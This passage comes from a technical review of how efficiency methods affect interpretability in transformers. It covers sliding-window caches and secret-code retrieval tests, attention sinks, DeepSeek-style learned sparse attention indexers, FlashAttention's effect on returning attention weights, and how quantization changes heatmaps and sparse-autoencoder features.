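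They then switched the window off without changing the weights. In prompts of 8,000 tokens, the model now found the key at every position they tried, so the mask had caused the failures. But at 16,000 and 32,000 tokens, the model produced only repetitive nonsense without the window, though it still found nearby keys with the window on.

### Secret codes in a rolling cache

DeLise and Cromelin got a very different result with an easier task. They limited the cache of five trained models to the newest 512 tokens, without further training. Each prompt contained a secret code, then filler about trees, weather and tools, and finally a request for the code. They compared the model's scores for four candidate codes, so guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time.

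Each model ran under three conditions. With the rolling cache, it processed the whole prompt in order and kept the keys and values it had already computed. In the control condition, it processed only the last 512 tokens, starting with an empty cache, so no information from earlier tokens could carry over. In the third condition, it processed the full prompt under its normal attention rules and scored nearly perfectly.

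The rolling cache discards its oldest entry only after processing a new token, so at the final step a model can still directly access a code just outside the last 512 tokens. With the code at that position, all five models scored 100 per cent using the rolling cache, while the control averaged 24.4 per cent. When the code was one token further back, the models could no longer access it directly. A second experiment used a longer phrase to introduce the code.

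| Model | Direct access just ended | Same, longer phrase | Longer phrase, eight tokens further back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 32% | 30% | near chance |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 47% | 35% | near chance |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82% | 79% | 56% |
| Mistral 7B | 97% | 95% | 89% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 100% | 98% | 96% |

In these trials the cache no longer held the code's keys and values, so a correct answer had to come from later tokens. Those tokens were filler about trees and weather, followed by the question. Someone who read only the text still in the cache would learn that there was a code, but not what it was.

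The third experiment tested longer distances. The researchers first told the model that a secret code would follow a certain marker, then placed the marker and code after a gap of 32 to 1,024 filler tokens. They also varied how far back the code lay, up to 256 tokens outside the final window. When the code had left the cache but the gap was shorter than the window, Muse Glimmer averaged 95.4 per cent and Mistral 54.2 per cent. When the code had left the cache and the gap was at least 512 tokens, they averaged 62.9 and 39.9 per cent, and the other three models stayed close to chance.

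Mistral may score 97 per cent here and zero in the test by Kannekanti and colleagues because the tasks require different amounts of information. Choosing among four codes takes two bits, while writing out a five-digit number takes about 17, so a small amount of retained information might be enough for the first task but not the second. The studies also used different versions of the model, one tuned to follow instructions and one not, and windows of 512 and 4,096 tokens. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time. DeLise and Cromelin warn that a failure to retrieve the code doesn't prove that no information about it remains.

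Mistral and Muse Glimmer are also the only two of the five that use sliding windows in their normal design, which suggests that training with windows teaches a model to pass information along. The evidence is thin, because ranking the five models by size would give nearly the same order, with only Mistral and Llama changing places. The models also differ in their training data and numerical precision. DeLise and Cromelin propose testing the idea by training matched models that differ only in whether their training included a rolling cache.

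### Models that alternate local and full attention

Muse Glimmer, which Meta released in August 2026, repeats a pattern of three layers with a 2,048-token window followed by one layer with full attention. DeLise and Cromelin cut the cache in both kinds of layer, so their results don't cover the model's normal operation, in which a quarter of the layers attend directly to the whole text.

*InfiX-V1* (2026) describes a model with the same ratio, in which the first layer also has full attention. Every window layer thus receives vectors that may already hold information from the entire text, so the reach formula no longer excludes any of it. Simply replacing three quarters of the full-attention layers with window layers made the model worse, but giving the window layers more heads and longer keys and values largely fixed this.

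Reading only the full-attention layers of such a model can mislead, because the long link in those layers may not join the source to the last token. Suppose the middle layer of the three-layer example has full attention while the other two keep their window of three. A source 1,000 tokens back then has nine paths to the last token, because each window layer can move the information by 0, 1 or 2 positions and the full layer covers the rest. The full layer connects the source directly to the last token in only one of these paths. In the other eight, the link starts one or two positions after the source, ends one or two positions before the last token, or both.

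### Attention sinks and what replaces them

Softmax makes each row of an attention matrix sum to one, so a head must distribute its full weight even when no token is relevant. In language models, much of that weight goes to the first few tokens, called attention sinks, regardless of their content. These sinks resemble the sink patches that disrupted token pruning in SigLIP 2, but the causal mask prevents them from holding information about later tokens.

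A sliding window eventually leaves the sinks behind, and a model trained with full attention then performs very badly. In *Sliding-Window Beats Linear Attention*, Jolicoeur-Martineau, Cameron and colleagues (2026) use the known remedy of keeping the first four tokens permanently in view. With these and only the 60 most recent tokens, a range of models kept on average 99 per cent of their original score across six benchmarks. Keeping the sinks makes the model stable again but does not restore its memory of earlier text. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5 7B fell from 75.6 per cent to zero with this setting, and it recovered only to 41.7 per cent with a window of 512.

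DeLise and Cromelin's cache did not keep the first tokens, which may have lowered the Qwen and Llama models' scores in the longer trials. Losing those tokens can't explain all of the results, since all five models still scored 100 per cent without them when the code was within reach.

Gemma 4, a family of Google models that process images and text, shows what can happen when a trained model can't attend to its usual attention sink. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (Zhang, Martin and colleagues, 2026) examined three sizes of Gemma 4, which uses a sliding window in most of its layers. In the paper's prompts, about 1,080 image tokens separated the opening text from the question, so the question could not attend to the opening text in those layers. A few image tokens received 63 to 81 per cent of the attention to the image, and at the layer where this concentration was strongest,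 the most attended token was never on the object the question was about.

To check whether the window was responsible, Zhang and colleagues shrank the image to 261 tokens so that the whole prompt fitted inside the window. The opening text's share of the question's attention rose from zero to between 37 and 49 per cent, and the image's share fell from between 51 and 60 per cent to between 14 and 19. The image tokens had been receiving attention that would otherwise have gone to the text. This conclusion is complicated because shrinking the image also made it coarser, and because the returning attention spread over the opening text, with little of it on the token that serves as the sink in the full-attention layers.

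Gemma 4's image sinks have value vectors of ordinary size and supply most of the attention output in their layers. In the other models in the study that have image sinks, the sinks took 29 to 77 per cent of the attention on the image but supplied only 3 to 16 per cent of the size of the attention layer's output, because their value vectors were tiny. A heatmap would look much the same in both cases, with a few bright patches away from the object, but only Gemma 4 depends on those patches.

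### Tracing the relay

Zhang and colleagues told these cases apart by altering the keys of the sink tokens so that these tokens would attract less attention, while leaving the queries and values unchanged. In the four full-attention models with strong sinks, the attention went back to the opening text and the answers barely changed. In Gemma 4, the output changed noticeably and the bright patches stayed.

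A similar method could locate the secret code. DeLise and Cromelin say that learning where the information travels would require direct interventions on the cached states, which they leave to later work. With activation patching, for example, an investigator could run two prompts that differ only in the code, say "ER" and "NG", until the code has left the cache. Everything the model still has about the code is then in the 512 remaining entries, so swapping the entire cache between the runs must swap the answers. The investigator could then swap smaller groups of tokens and layers to find the smallest set that still changes "ER" to "NG". This search is easier with a rolling cache than with full attention, where the model could attend to the code itself at any layer.

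Patching a single layer can miss some of the information. In the example with three layers and a source three positions back, replacing the vectors of the two tokens in between after the first layer interrupts five of the seven paths. The other two paths leave the source only in the second layer, so the investigator has to replace the vectors of the same two tokens after that layer as well. Patching one token at a time can also miss information, since several tokens may hold copies of the code and any one of them may be enough for the answer. A token may therefore have carried the code even if replacing its vector doesn't change the answer.

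## Do the tokens picked by learned sparse attention show what the model used?

Learned sparse attention chooses tokens by their content, unlike a sliding window, which keeps the newest tokens whatever they contain. A model can therefore attend directly to a secret code 100,000 tokens back. The list of chosen tokens also looks like an explanation of the output. DeepSeek introduced the best-known version, DeepSeek Sparse Attention (DSA), in September 2025. *Average-Case Lower Bounds For Sparse-Attention LLMs* (Ding, 2026) lists six families of open-weight models that had adopted DSA or something similar by October 2026.

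### How the indexer chooses

In DSA, each layer has a small extra component called the indexer, which runs before the main attention. For each token t, the layer takes three steps:

1. The indexer gives every earlier token s a score.
2. The layer keeps the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores.
3. The main attention runs on those tokens alone, and all its heads use the same list.

DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-V3.2*, defines the score as

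I(t, s) = Σ_j w_j(t) · ReLU(q_j(t) · k(s))

where j runs over the indexer's own heads. Learned matrices turn the vector of token t into a query q_j(t) and a weight w_j(t) for each head, and they turn the vector of token s into one key k(s) that all the heads share. These queries and keys are separate from those of the main attention. Suppose there are two heads with weights 1 and 0.5. An earlier token whose dot products are 2 and −3 scores 1 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 = 2, because the ReLU removes the negative value. A token with dot products of 1 and 4 scores 3 and ranks higher.

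DeepSeek added the indexer to a model that already had full attention. At first it froze the rest of the model and trained only the indexer, for 1,000 steps. The target p(t, s) was the full attention that token t paid to token s, summed over all heads and rescaled so that each row added up to one. If r(t, s) is the softmax of the index scores, the loss was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence

Σ_t Σ_s p(t, s) log(p(t, s) / r(t, s))

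which is zero when the indexer reproduces the attention distribution exactly. DeepSeek then switched the selection on and trained the whole model on another 944 billion tokens. The indexer still learned only by imitating attention, while the rest of the model learned only from predicting the next token.

The indexer therefore learned which tokens attract attention rather than which ones improve a prediction, so all the doubts about treating attention weights as explanations also apply to its list. In the second stage, the loss covered only the selected tokens, so it did not correct the indexer for wrongly leaving a token out.

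For a text of L tokens, DSA reduces the computation in the main attention from order L² to order Lk, where k is 2,048. The last token of a 128,000-token text attends to about a sixtieth as many keys as it would under full attention. The indexer's computation still grows with L² because it scores every pair of tokens, although each score takes little computation. In *LongCat Sparse Attention*, Zan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) timed one attention layer during text generation. The indexer took 26 per cent of the time with about 4,000 tokens in the cache, 61 per cent with 128,000 and 90 per cent with a million.

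### What a place on the list proves

Exclusion is stronger evidence than selection. An excluded token gets a weight of exactly zero in every head of the layer, so it can't directly affect the current token there. It may still have an indirect effect through other tokens that took up its information in earlier layers. Ding points out that two layers with 2,048 picks each can connect more than four million tokens.

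Each token also has a separate list in every layer. DeepSeek-V3.2 has 61 layers (Dilbaz, Krishna and colleagues, 2026, *Multi-layer Indexer*), so its lists for a single output token could include up to 124,928 different tokens, nearly all of a 128,000-token text. An investigator has to check all 61 lists to show that a passage had no direct route to the output token.

Summing attention over 128 heads is unlikely to hide a token that matters to only one of them, because the list holds 2,048 tokens. A token that gets more than about 6 per cent of a single head's weight has more than 1/2,048 of the total, and fewer than 2,048 tokens can have that much. A perfect indexer would therefore include every such token, though real indexers are less accurate.

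A token's inclusion proves much less, because the layer fills all 2,048 places however few tokens are relevant. In a text shorter than that, it selects every token. *Latent Sparse Attention* (2026) tested the language model Qwen-3.8-27B on texts of 128,000 tokens, letting each token attend only to the first few tokens, a recent window and the k other tokens with the highest true attention weights. With k = 512, the model kept 98 per cent of its accuracy on RULER, a set of long-text tests, and it could still find a single hidden fact with k = 16. This was a different model with an ideal selector, but if 16 selected tokens can be enough, being one of 2,048 is weak evidence that a token mattered.

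An investigator can also read the main attention's weights on the selected tokens, and many of these weights may be close to zero. But they don't explain why the indexer selected those tokens. The index score is a sum over indexer heads, so it can be split exactly into each head's contribution. The vectors the indexer compares are harder to interpret, because after the first layer they contain information from many other tokens.

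Gradients can't measure how the indexer's choice of tokens affects the output. A tiny change in an index score doesn't change which tokens are selected unless two are almost tied for the last place, so the gradient of the output with respect to the scores is zero. Gradient-based attribution therefore treats the selection as fixed and assigns no relevance to the indexer, much as relevance propagation assigns none to queries and keys when it holds the attention weights constant.

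### The LongCat test

Zan and colleagues examined which tokens an indexer selects when only one line of a prompt contains the answer. Their prompt had about 6,000 tokens and consisted mostly of 78 lines in the same format, each pairing one long random identifier with another. It ended with a question asking for the partner of one identifier. In layer 26, the indexer selected 58 per cent of the tokens in the line with the answer, averaged over the tokens of the question, compared with an average of 22 per cent for all lines. Within the answer's line, it selected the two identifiers more often than the surrounding words.

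The 22 per cent mostly reflects the length of the prompt. The LongCat version of DSA always keeps the first 16 tokens and the latest 1,024, and the indexer picks 1,008 more from the remaining 5,000 or so. A random choice would take about 20 per cent of every line, so the indexer chose the right line nearly three times as often as chance.

That is good evidence that this indexer can find a relevant line, but it comes from one prompt and one selection, which layers 26 and 27 share. Matching was also easy because the question repeated the identifier exactly. A harder test would use evidence that shares no wording with the question. Zan and colleagues did not remove the line from the selection to see whether the answer changed.

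They also compared the lists with full attention in four layers. Only 56 to 66 per cent of the selected tokens were among the 2,048 with the highest full-attention weights, so roughly 700 to 900 tokens on each list were not. The lists still retained 95 to 98 per cent of the total weight. Much of that weight comes from tokens that are always kept, which makes the high retention weaker evidence that the indexer selects well. In a separate measurement on a full-attention model, the first tokens and the recent window alone held about 83 per cent of the attention.

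### Lists borrowed from another layer

The growing computation the indexer requires has led engineers to run it in fewer layers. In *IndexCache* (Bai, Dong and colleagues, 2026), some layers run an indexer and the layers after them reuse its list of tokens. A model with 30 billion weights kept nearly all its performance with a quarter of its indexers. Dilbaz and colleagues report that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 model uses one indexer for every four layers.

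If a layer borrows its token list from another layer, a token left off the list still gets zero weight, just as it would with the layer's own list. But a token's presence on the list is weaker evidence that the layer used it, because it may have been selected for its role in another layer. Bai and colleagues prove that training a shared indexer on several layers has the same effect as training it on the average of their attention distributions. For example, if a token gets 2 per cent of the attention in one layer and none in the other three, the indexer's target for it is 0.5 per cent. That is easily enough to place it among the 2,048 selected tokens, so it appears on all four layers' lists.

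How much this matters depends on how similar the layers' own choices would have been. Bai and colleagues found that neighbouring layers in their model shared 70 to 100 per cent of their selected tokens. Dilbaz and colleagues report a Jaccard overlap (the number of tokens on both lists divided by the number on either) of 0.42 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 0.26 for GLM-5. If the lists are the same length, this means the layers share 59 and 41 per cent of their tokens, so part of the disagreement comes from the choice of measure. The rest may reflect differences between the models.

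Dilbaz and colleagues then made each layer use the list from the layer before it, which replaced about two fifths of the tokens in DeepSeek-V3.2 and three fifths in GLM-5. Scores on two collections of long-text tasks changed by less than 1 per cent. On RULER, they fell by 2.1 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2 and rose by 2.3 per cent for GLM-5. Much of a list is evidently replaceable, although the swap applied only while the models were writing their answers. While the models read the prompt, each layer still used its own list and could pass information on to later tokens. But the lists do matter, since GLM-5 could no longer find any hidden facts when only one in 16 layers kept its indexer and the others copied lists.

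### Searching blocks before tokens

Another way to save time is to avoid scoring every token. *HISA* (Xu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) divides the text into blocks of 128 tokens and averages the indexer keys within each block. The indexer scores these averages, keeps 64 blocks and then scores only the 8,192 tokens inside them to choose the usual 2,048.

With the block search, a missing token may have had a high score that the indexer never computed. Suppose the indexer has a single head of weight 1, and a block contains one token that would score 64 and 127 tokens with keys of zero. The block's average scores 0.5, so it loses to a block in which every token would score 1. Xu and colleagues give a real example with the question "When did William Le Poer Trench's father die?" The model gave the correct date, 26 April 1872, with the full search, but with the block search it answered 24 November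 1837, a date from elsewhere in the text. They attribute the error to the averaging, which can blur the relations between family members with similar titles. Someone reading the list of tokens picked by the block search might conclude that the model had scored the right passage as irrelevant, when the search had probably missed it.

The Jaccard overlap between the block search and the full search fell from 97 per cent for tokens near the start of the text to 79 per cent at about 18,500 tokens. The block search keeps every block up to 8,192 tokens, so the two methods should agree perfectly until then, and a few points of the difference must have a cause other than skipped blocks. *AttentionIndex* (2026) evaluates faster searches by recall, the share of the full search's list that they recover. This measures agreement with the original indexer, which may itself have missed tokens that the model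 needed. *SPIN* (2026) skips tokens that scored low at earlier steps of generation, so a token can be missing because of its score for an earlier word.

DeepSeek-V4 compresses the text before the selection, producing one entry for every four tokens. Each selected entry therefore summarizes several tokens, and the selection can't show which of them mattered. In *Periodic Weak Spots*, Zhu, Yi and colleagues (2026) found that the model's retrieval accuracy in prompts of 128,000 tokens differed by up to 40 percentage points depending on where a fact fell relative to the boundaries between summaries. In one coding example, they lengthened a decorative comment one token at a time, and the model's preferred completion switched between "8" and "32" every two tokens.

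GLM-5.3-Flash selects groups of four tokens but then attends to the original tokens. To test the role of selection, Xu and colleagues replaced group selection with token selection and left the weights unchanged. The gap between the best and worst positions shrank from 5.9 to 2.7 points, but the uncertainty is large enough that the true reduction could be zero.

### Removing and swapping selected tokens

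All these swaps change whole lists or the rule that produces them. No published study appears to have removed individual tokens from a DSA model's lists to test whether each one affected the answer.

The closest experiment, reported in *Understanding Sparse Attention Selectivity in Long-Context Foundation Models via Counterfactual Evaluation*, uses block selection in four smaller models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Ren, Sun and colleagues (2026) kept the prompt fixed and forced the model to see either the block with the correct evidence or one with misleading evidence. In 13 of 16 combinations of model, task and degree of sparsity, showing the misleading block significantly raised the log-probability of the wrong answer relative to the right one. The effect ranged from a 2 per cent change in the odds to an eightfold one. The three null results included both of Mistral's on a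 task about scientific claims. Replaying the model's own selection never changed an answer, so the replay procedure itself did not cause the effect.

The selection can thus affect the answer, but it doesn't reveal which evidence the model relied on. In a second experiment, Ren and colleagues placed three almost identical blocks in a prompt. One contained the label of the right answer, one the label of a wrong answer, and one only filler. The selector kept the two blocks with labels about equally often, and both far more often than the filler. When both labels are selected, the selection doesn't show which answer the model will give.

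Removing single tokens from a DSA list would have its own problems. If the layer replaces the removed token with the one ranked 2,049th, the test measures the difference between the two tokens. If it leaves the place empty, the softmax redistributes the removed token's weight among the rest. Either way, the test removes only the token's direct effect, and the token can still affect the output through later tokens. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) estimates the effect of removing a passage by setting its attention weights to zero, and acknowledges that this ignores the passage's influence on the keys and values of later tokens.

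A token's importance also depends on which others remain, as Mirzanejad (2026) shows in *When Exact Token Importance Is Not Enough* with an attention head that has only four tokens:

| Token | Attention weight | Value | Output if only this token is deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 4 | 1.69 |
| 2 | 0.1 | −2 | 2.61 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 1 | 2.44 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 2.7 | 1.60 |

With all four tokens, the output is 2.15. Tokens 1 and 4 change the head's prediction most when deleted individually, but keeping only those two gives an output of 3.07 because nothing offsets token 1's high value. Keeping tokens 3 and 4 instead gives 2.21, and the KL divergence from the original prediction is 133 times smaller. Mirzanejad found the same problem in three trained language models when choosing four tokens from a pool of 24. In 164 of 180 cases, another set of four had at least 10% less error than the four that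 mattered most individually. These tests changed one full-attention head at a time, and the problem may be smaller with 2,048 tokens.

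## Can an optimisation that keeps the predictions still change the explanation?

Fused kernels and quantization usually keep the predictions and, unlike windows, merges and token lists, don't leave out any of the computation. The network still runs every layer and compares the same pairs of tokens as before. A fused kernel only stops saving the attention weights, but quantization changes the numbers the network uses to compute everything else.

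### Attention without an attention matrix

In attention, a graphics processor often spends more time moving numbers than multiplying them. The main memory of Nvidia's A100 holds 40 to 80 GB and transfers up to 2 TB a second, while the small memories beside its processing units transfer about 19 TB a second but hold only 192 KB each (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022, *FlashAttention*). Standard attention writes the whole table of scores to main memory, reads it back for the softmax, writes the resulting weights and reads them again to sum the values. FlashAttention instead splits the queries, keys and values into blocks that fit in the fast memory (tiling) and finishes its work on each block there.

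The softmax makes this difficult, because every weight in a row depends on the sum over the whole row. The kernel therefore uses a running softmax. For each query it keeps the highest score so far, m, the sum of exponentials relative to that score, ℓ, and the output so far, o. When a block with scores s_j and values v_j arrives, it updates all three:

- m′ = max(m, highest s_j)
- ℓ′ = e^(m − m′) ℓ + Σ_j e^(s_j − m′)
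- o′ = (e^(m − m′) ℓ o + Σ_j e^(s_j − m′) v_j) / ℓ′

Suppose four tokens have scores of ln 2, 0, ln 4 and 0, and values of 4, 1, 2 and 8. The exponentials are 2, 1, 4 and 1, so the ordinary softmax gives weights of 2/8, 1/8, 4/8 and 1/8 and an output of 3.125. If the kernel processes the tokens in blocks of two, it has a running sum ℓ = 1.5 and a running output o = 3 after the first block. The second block raises the highest score from ln 2 to ln 4, so the kernel halves the old sum to 0.75 and adds 1 and 0.25 to get 2. The output is then (0.75 × 3 + 1 × 2 + 0.25 × 8) / 2 = 3.125. The kernel gets the same result as the ordinary softmax without ever holding all four final weights at once.

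In a test on GPT-2 medium, Dao and colleagues' kernel did 13 per cent more arithmetic than standard attention because it recomputed the attention weights when calculating gradients. But it took 7.3 milliseconds instead of 41.7 because it moved 4.4 GB of data instead of 40.3. *FlashAttention-2* (2023) describes the method as free of approximation. Its outputs can still differ from those of standard attention in the last digits, because the kernel adds numbers in a different order.

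For a layer with 32 heads, a text of 8,192 tokens and two bytes per number, the matrices that the kernel avoids storing would take 8,192 × 8,192 × 32 × 2 bytes, or 4 GiB. Keeping them for 32 layers would take 128 GiB, more than an A100 holds. At 131,072 tokens, a single layer would need 1 TiB.

The layer's output takes only 64 MiB at 8,192 tokens, if each head produces 128 numbers per token. *DART* (2026) explains that FlashAttention also stores one number for each row, the logarithm of the row's sum of exponentials. Subtracting this logarithm from a score and taking the exponential gives the weight. In the example, the logarithm is ln 8, so the first token, with a score of ln 2, has a weight of e^(ln 2 − ln 8) = 0.25. To see only what the last token attended to, an investigator can recompute one row per head, which takes 512 KiB for the whole layer.

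### What happens when a tool asks for the weights

Attention rollout and similar tools need the software to return full attention matrices. Hugging Face's *Attention backends*, part of the documentation for the widely used transformers library, describes several implementations of the same computation. The basic one, called eager, builds the full matrix. Users can switch a loaded model to it with one command, but they lose the speed of the faster implementations. In *Help me understand output_attentions & Whisper's attention mechanism options*, a user wants to speed up Whisper, a speech recognition model, but also needs the time at which each word occurs. The software uses attention weights to find those times, and the faster implementations do not return the weights.

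Other versions make the switch without telling the user. gante (2025), a contributor to the transformers library, proposed that compiled models should silently use eager attention whenever someone requests the weights. If the two implementations compute the same thing, the switch only takes more time and memory, but they haven't always done so. *Fix llama model sdpa attention forward function masking bug when output_attentions=True* corrected a masking error in Llama and several other models that appeared when users requested the weights. Before the fix, someone inspecting attention could have been looking at a computation that the model didn't normally perform. The fix also added tests to check that the fast and eager outputs match.

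In some versions, the setting for switching off chosen heads also worked only when attention ran in eager mode. A researcher who used that setting with a fused kernel would have seen no change in the output and might have concluded that the heads did nothing. The FlashAttention package can return attention weights, but only for debugging, and according to the documentation in Context7's *flash attention*, they may not be scaled correctly.

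Explanations based on gradients are less affected, because the kernel returns gradients for the queries, keys and values. Even relevance propagation with constant attention weights is possible, because the gradient passes only through the values if the investigator treats the queries and keys as constants before calling the kernel.

Singh gives FlashAttention the same interpretability score as the standard transformer because the two are mathematically identical. That score seems right for anyone who can rerun the model, but it is too generous for an auditor who has only a deployed system's records, which contain no attention weights.

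### How rounding can change a gradient more than a prediction

Quantization replaces each weight with the nearest of a small number of levels. In a simple version with b bits, all the weights in a row share one step size s, which is the largest absolute weight in the row divided by 2^(b−1) − 1. Each weight w becomes s × round(w/s). The largest absolute weight is 7 steps from zero with 4 bits and 127 steps with 8 bits.

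Consider a neuron with weights of 0.70, 0.16, 0.16 and −0.34, followed by a ReLU. Rounding the weights to 4 bits, with a step of 0.1, gives 0.7, 0.2, 0.2 and −0.3. If the inputs are 0, 1, 1 and 1, rounding changes the weighted sum from −0.02 to 0.1. The neuron's output rises from 0 to 0.1, which won't change the prediction if the winning class is far ahead. But the gradient of that output with respect to the four inputs changes from zero to 0.7, 0.2, 0.2 and −0.3, so a gradient-based explanation would start to credit inputs for their effect through this neuron. With 8 bits, the sum stays at about −0.02 and the neuron stays off.

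Feature maps can also change without affecting the label, because the label depends only on which class has the highest score. Changes in different maps may cancel out before they reach the classifier, or be too small to change the top class.

### The heatmap experiment

Rabbi, Farabe and Rahman (2026), in *Same Predictions, Different Reasons*, measured how much quantization changes the heatmaps of five convolutional networks. They fine-tuned each network on two tasks, telling pizza from steak and bikes from bicycles, then quantized only its weights, to 8 and to 4 bits. They made the heatmaps with Grad-CAM and with LIME, which alters the image many times and fits a simple model to the changes in the network's output. The table gives the average correlation between each quantized network's maps and the original's.

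| Network | Grad-CAM, 8-bit | Grad-CAM, 4-bit | LIME, 8-bit | LIME, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet161 | 0.977 | 0.975 | 0.987 | 0.984 |
| VGG19 | 0.982 | 0.958 | 0.963 | 0.831 |
| ResNet18 | 0.878 | 0.715 | 0.825 | 0.556 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.811 | 0.748 | 0.384 | 0.284 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.670 | 0.593 | 0.228 | 0.109 |

DenseNet161's explanations changed little at either precision and VGG19's only slightly more, while EfficientNet-B0's changed a great deal even at 8 bits. Rabbi and colleagues also measured the intersection over union of the top fifth of the pixels in each pair of LIME maps. Two random selections of that size would score about 0.11. EfficientNet-B0 scored 0.143 at 8 bits and 0.128 at 4, so its most important regions before and after quantization overlapped little more than they would by chance. They cite an earlier study that used quantization during training and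 also found this network highly sensitive. They attribute the differences between networks to their designs, such as DenseNet's many connections between layers, but didn't test this.

The maps don't fully support the title's claim. LIME's alterations are random, so two runs on the same network can produce different maps. A fair test would repeat LIME on the unquantized network and use the disagreement between runs as a baseline, but the study reports no such control. DenseNet161's near-perfect agreement suggests that the noise is small for that network, though it may be larger for others. Grad-CAM doesn't sample randomly, so its changes come from the new weights. Even so, as the neuron in the earlier example shows, a gradient can change sharply while the output hardly changes.

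The deletion and insertion tests give little evidence that the network's reasoning changed. For EfficientNet-B0 with LIME, the gap between the insertion and deletion scores was 0.156 at full precision, 0.179 at 8 bits and 0.141 at 4 bits (a larger gap is better). Maps with almost nothing in common scored about equally well, each on its own version of the network. The network may have come to rely on different pixels, or the evidence may be spread over so many pixels that many different maps can score well. Testing the old map on the quantized network and the new map on the original would help to tell which.

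Rabbi and colleagues present a stronger case, using images that the original network classified correctly and the quantized one got wrong. For these images, the mean correlations between the two networks' Grad-CAM maps were negative, ranging from −0.63 to −0.05. The researchers conclude that the quantized network relied on different evidence. But if each map explains the label that its own network chose, one might show the evidence for pizza and the other the evidence for steak. The maps might then look like opposites even if the network had barely changed.

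A model's output can also change a lot while its predicted label stays the same. In the published example, EfficientNet-B0's confidence fell from 0.924 to 0.539 at 8 bits, close to the 0.5 of a random guess between two classes. The explanation changed too, which is unsurprising given such a large drop in confidence.

### Do features in language models survive?

Researchers often study a language model's activations with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation vector as the sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. These directions, called features, are meant to undo superposition, and ideally each stands for one concept. Training an autoencoder takes a lot of compute, so it matters whether one trained on the original model still works on the compressed model.

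In *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, Duan (2026) ran the original and quantized versions of two models on the same text and used the same sparse autoencoder to extract features from both versions. Duan counted a feature as surviving if its activations in the two versions had a correlation above 0.9.

| Bits | Pythia-70M, survived | Gemma-2-2B, survived | Gemma-2-2B, correlation below 0.5 |
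|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98.3% | 99.1% | 0% |
| 7 | 86.3% | 81.3% | 0% |
| 6 | 62.4% | 51.3% | 0% |
| 5 | 38.0% | 27.7% | 5.9% |
| 4 | 14.5% | 12.4% | 54.7% |

Duan ran the control that the heatmap study lacked, comparing the unquantized Pythia with itself. The correlation was exactly 1, so the tool did not cause the drift. The survival rates depend on the cutoff, however, and lowering it to 0.8 raises Pythia's rate at 6 bits from 62 to 80 per cent. Most of the features lost at 6 bits were degraded rather than destroyed.

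The paper's claim about perplexity is less well supported. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Duan reports that Gemma's perplexity improved by 5.6 per cent at 7 bits even though nearly a fifth of its features had degraded. But the unquantized Gemma scored 459 under one procedure and 46 under another, while Qwen3-4B scores about 8 on the same collection of text, so Gemma was evidently not working normally in this test. The Pythia result is more reliable evidence. At 7 bits, Pythia's perplexity rose by only 2.3 per cent while 13.7 per cent of its features fell below the cutoff.

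Pruning damages much the same features as rounding does. Duan removed enough of the smallest weights (16 to 18 per cent) to raise perplexity about as much as 6-bit rounding did, then ranked features by damage under each method. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.98. The damage was greatest in features with weak peak activations, presumably because a small disturbance is large relative to a weak signal.

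Two studies of heavier pruning report better results from reusing autoencoders. Both used Wanda, which removes weights that are small or that multiply weak inputs. Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, removed half of the weights from GPT-2 and Gemma-2-2B and found that the original autoencoders worked nearly as well as new ones trained on the pruned models. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, removed half of the weights from Gemma 3 1B and found that an existing autoencoder failed to reproduce only 2.4 per cent of the variation in the model's activations, compared with 1.1 per cent before pruning.

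However, that pruned Gemma's perplexity had risen from 64 to 34,020. The autoencoder was accurately reconstructing the activations of a model that could no longer predict text, so good reconstruction is weak evidence that an explanation still holds. Borobia and colleagues also found that only 1 to 4 per cent of features matched closely between autoencoders trained on the same model from different random seeds. A newly trained dictionary may therefore look different even if the model has not changed, which is a reason to use a fixed one, as Duan does.

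Singh and Sajjad (2025), in *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, counted inactive and influential neurons and found no drastic change at 8 or 4 bits. In the first layer of OPT-6.7B, 23.4 per cent of neurons were inactive on all their data at both precisions and in the original model. The number of neurons that contributed strongly to predictions varied more, falling from 1,487 to 1,113 in the three layers they examined in Mistral 7B at 4 bits. But counts can't show whether an explanation still applies to the quantised model, because the same number of neurons could have different functions.

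### Do circuits locate the damage?

If quantization harmed a task by disrupting its circuit, the tasks whose circuits changed most should lose the most accuracy. Hu and Ramachandran tested this in *The Structure of Quantization Damage in LLMs* (2026), using nine models quantized to 4 bits and 22 tasks. For each task, they measured how far the pattern of activity across attention heads had shifted. The correlation between this shift and the loss of accuracy was 0.377, but fell to 0.054 once they controlled for the model and the type of task. Their measure is only a rough stand-in for a circuit, because it doesn't establish which heads the task needs.

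They also restored layers to 8 bits to see which ones recovered the lost accuracy. Activation patching had identified the first and last MLPs as the most important for the predictions, yet restoring those two layers recovered at most 13 per cent of the loss in six of the nine models. Recovering three quarters of the loss required restoring about half of the layers on average. The layers a circuit relies on most are therefore a poor guide to where rounding reduces accuracy. At 8 bits, the models lost almost no accuracy.

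*Task-Circuit Quantization* (2025) reports that keeping a small set of important weights at 16 bits nearly doubled a 2-bit model's score on school mathematics problems. This is compatible with Hu and Ramachandran's results, because they restored only whole layers, and the important weights may be scattered across many of them.

Sathyanarayanan and Xu (2026), in *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove*, rounded activations instead of weights. At 4 bits, with the best settings, perplexity rose by 6 to 16 per cent, while accuracy on factual questions fell by 10 to 23 per cent, and most of the lost facts were rare. Patching showed that the damage to retrieval from the prompt passed through a few dozen heads. Random noise of the same size passed through the same heads. Keeping them at 8 bits did not repair the model, because the errors came from elsewhere and only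 became visible in these heads.

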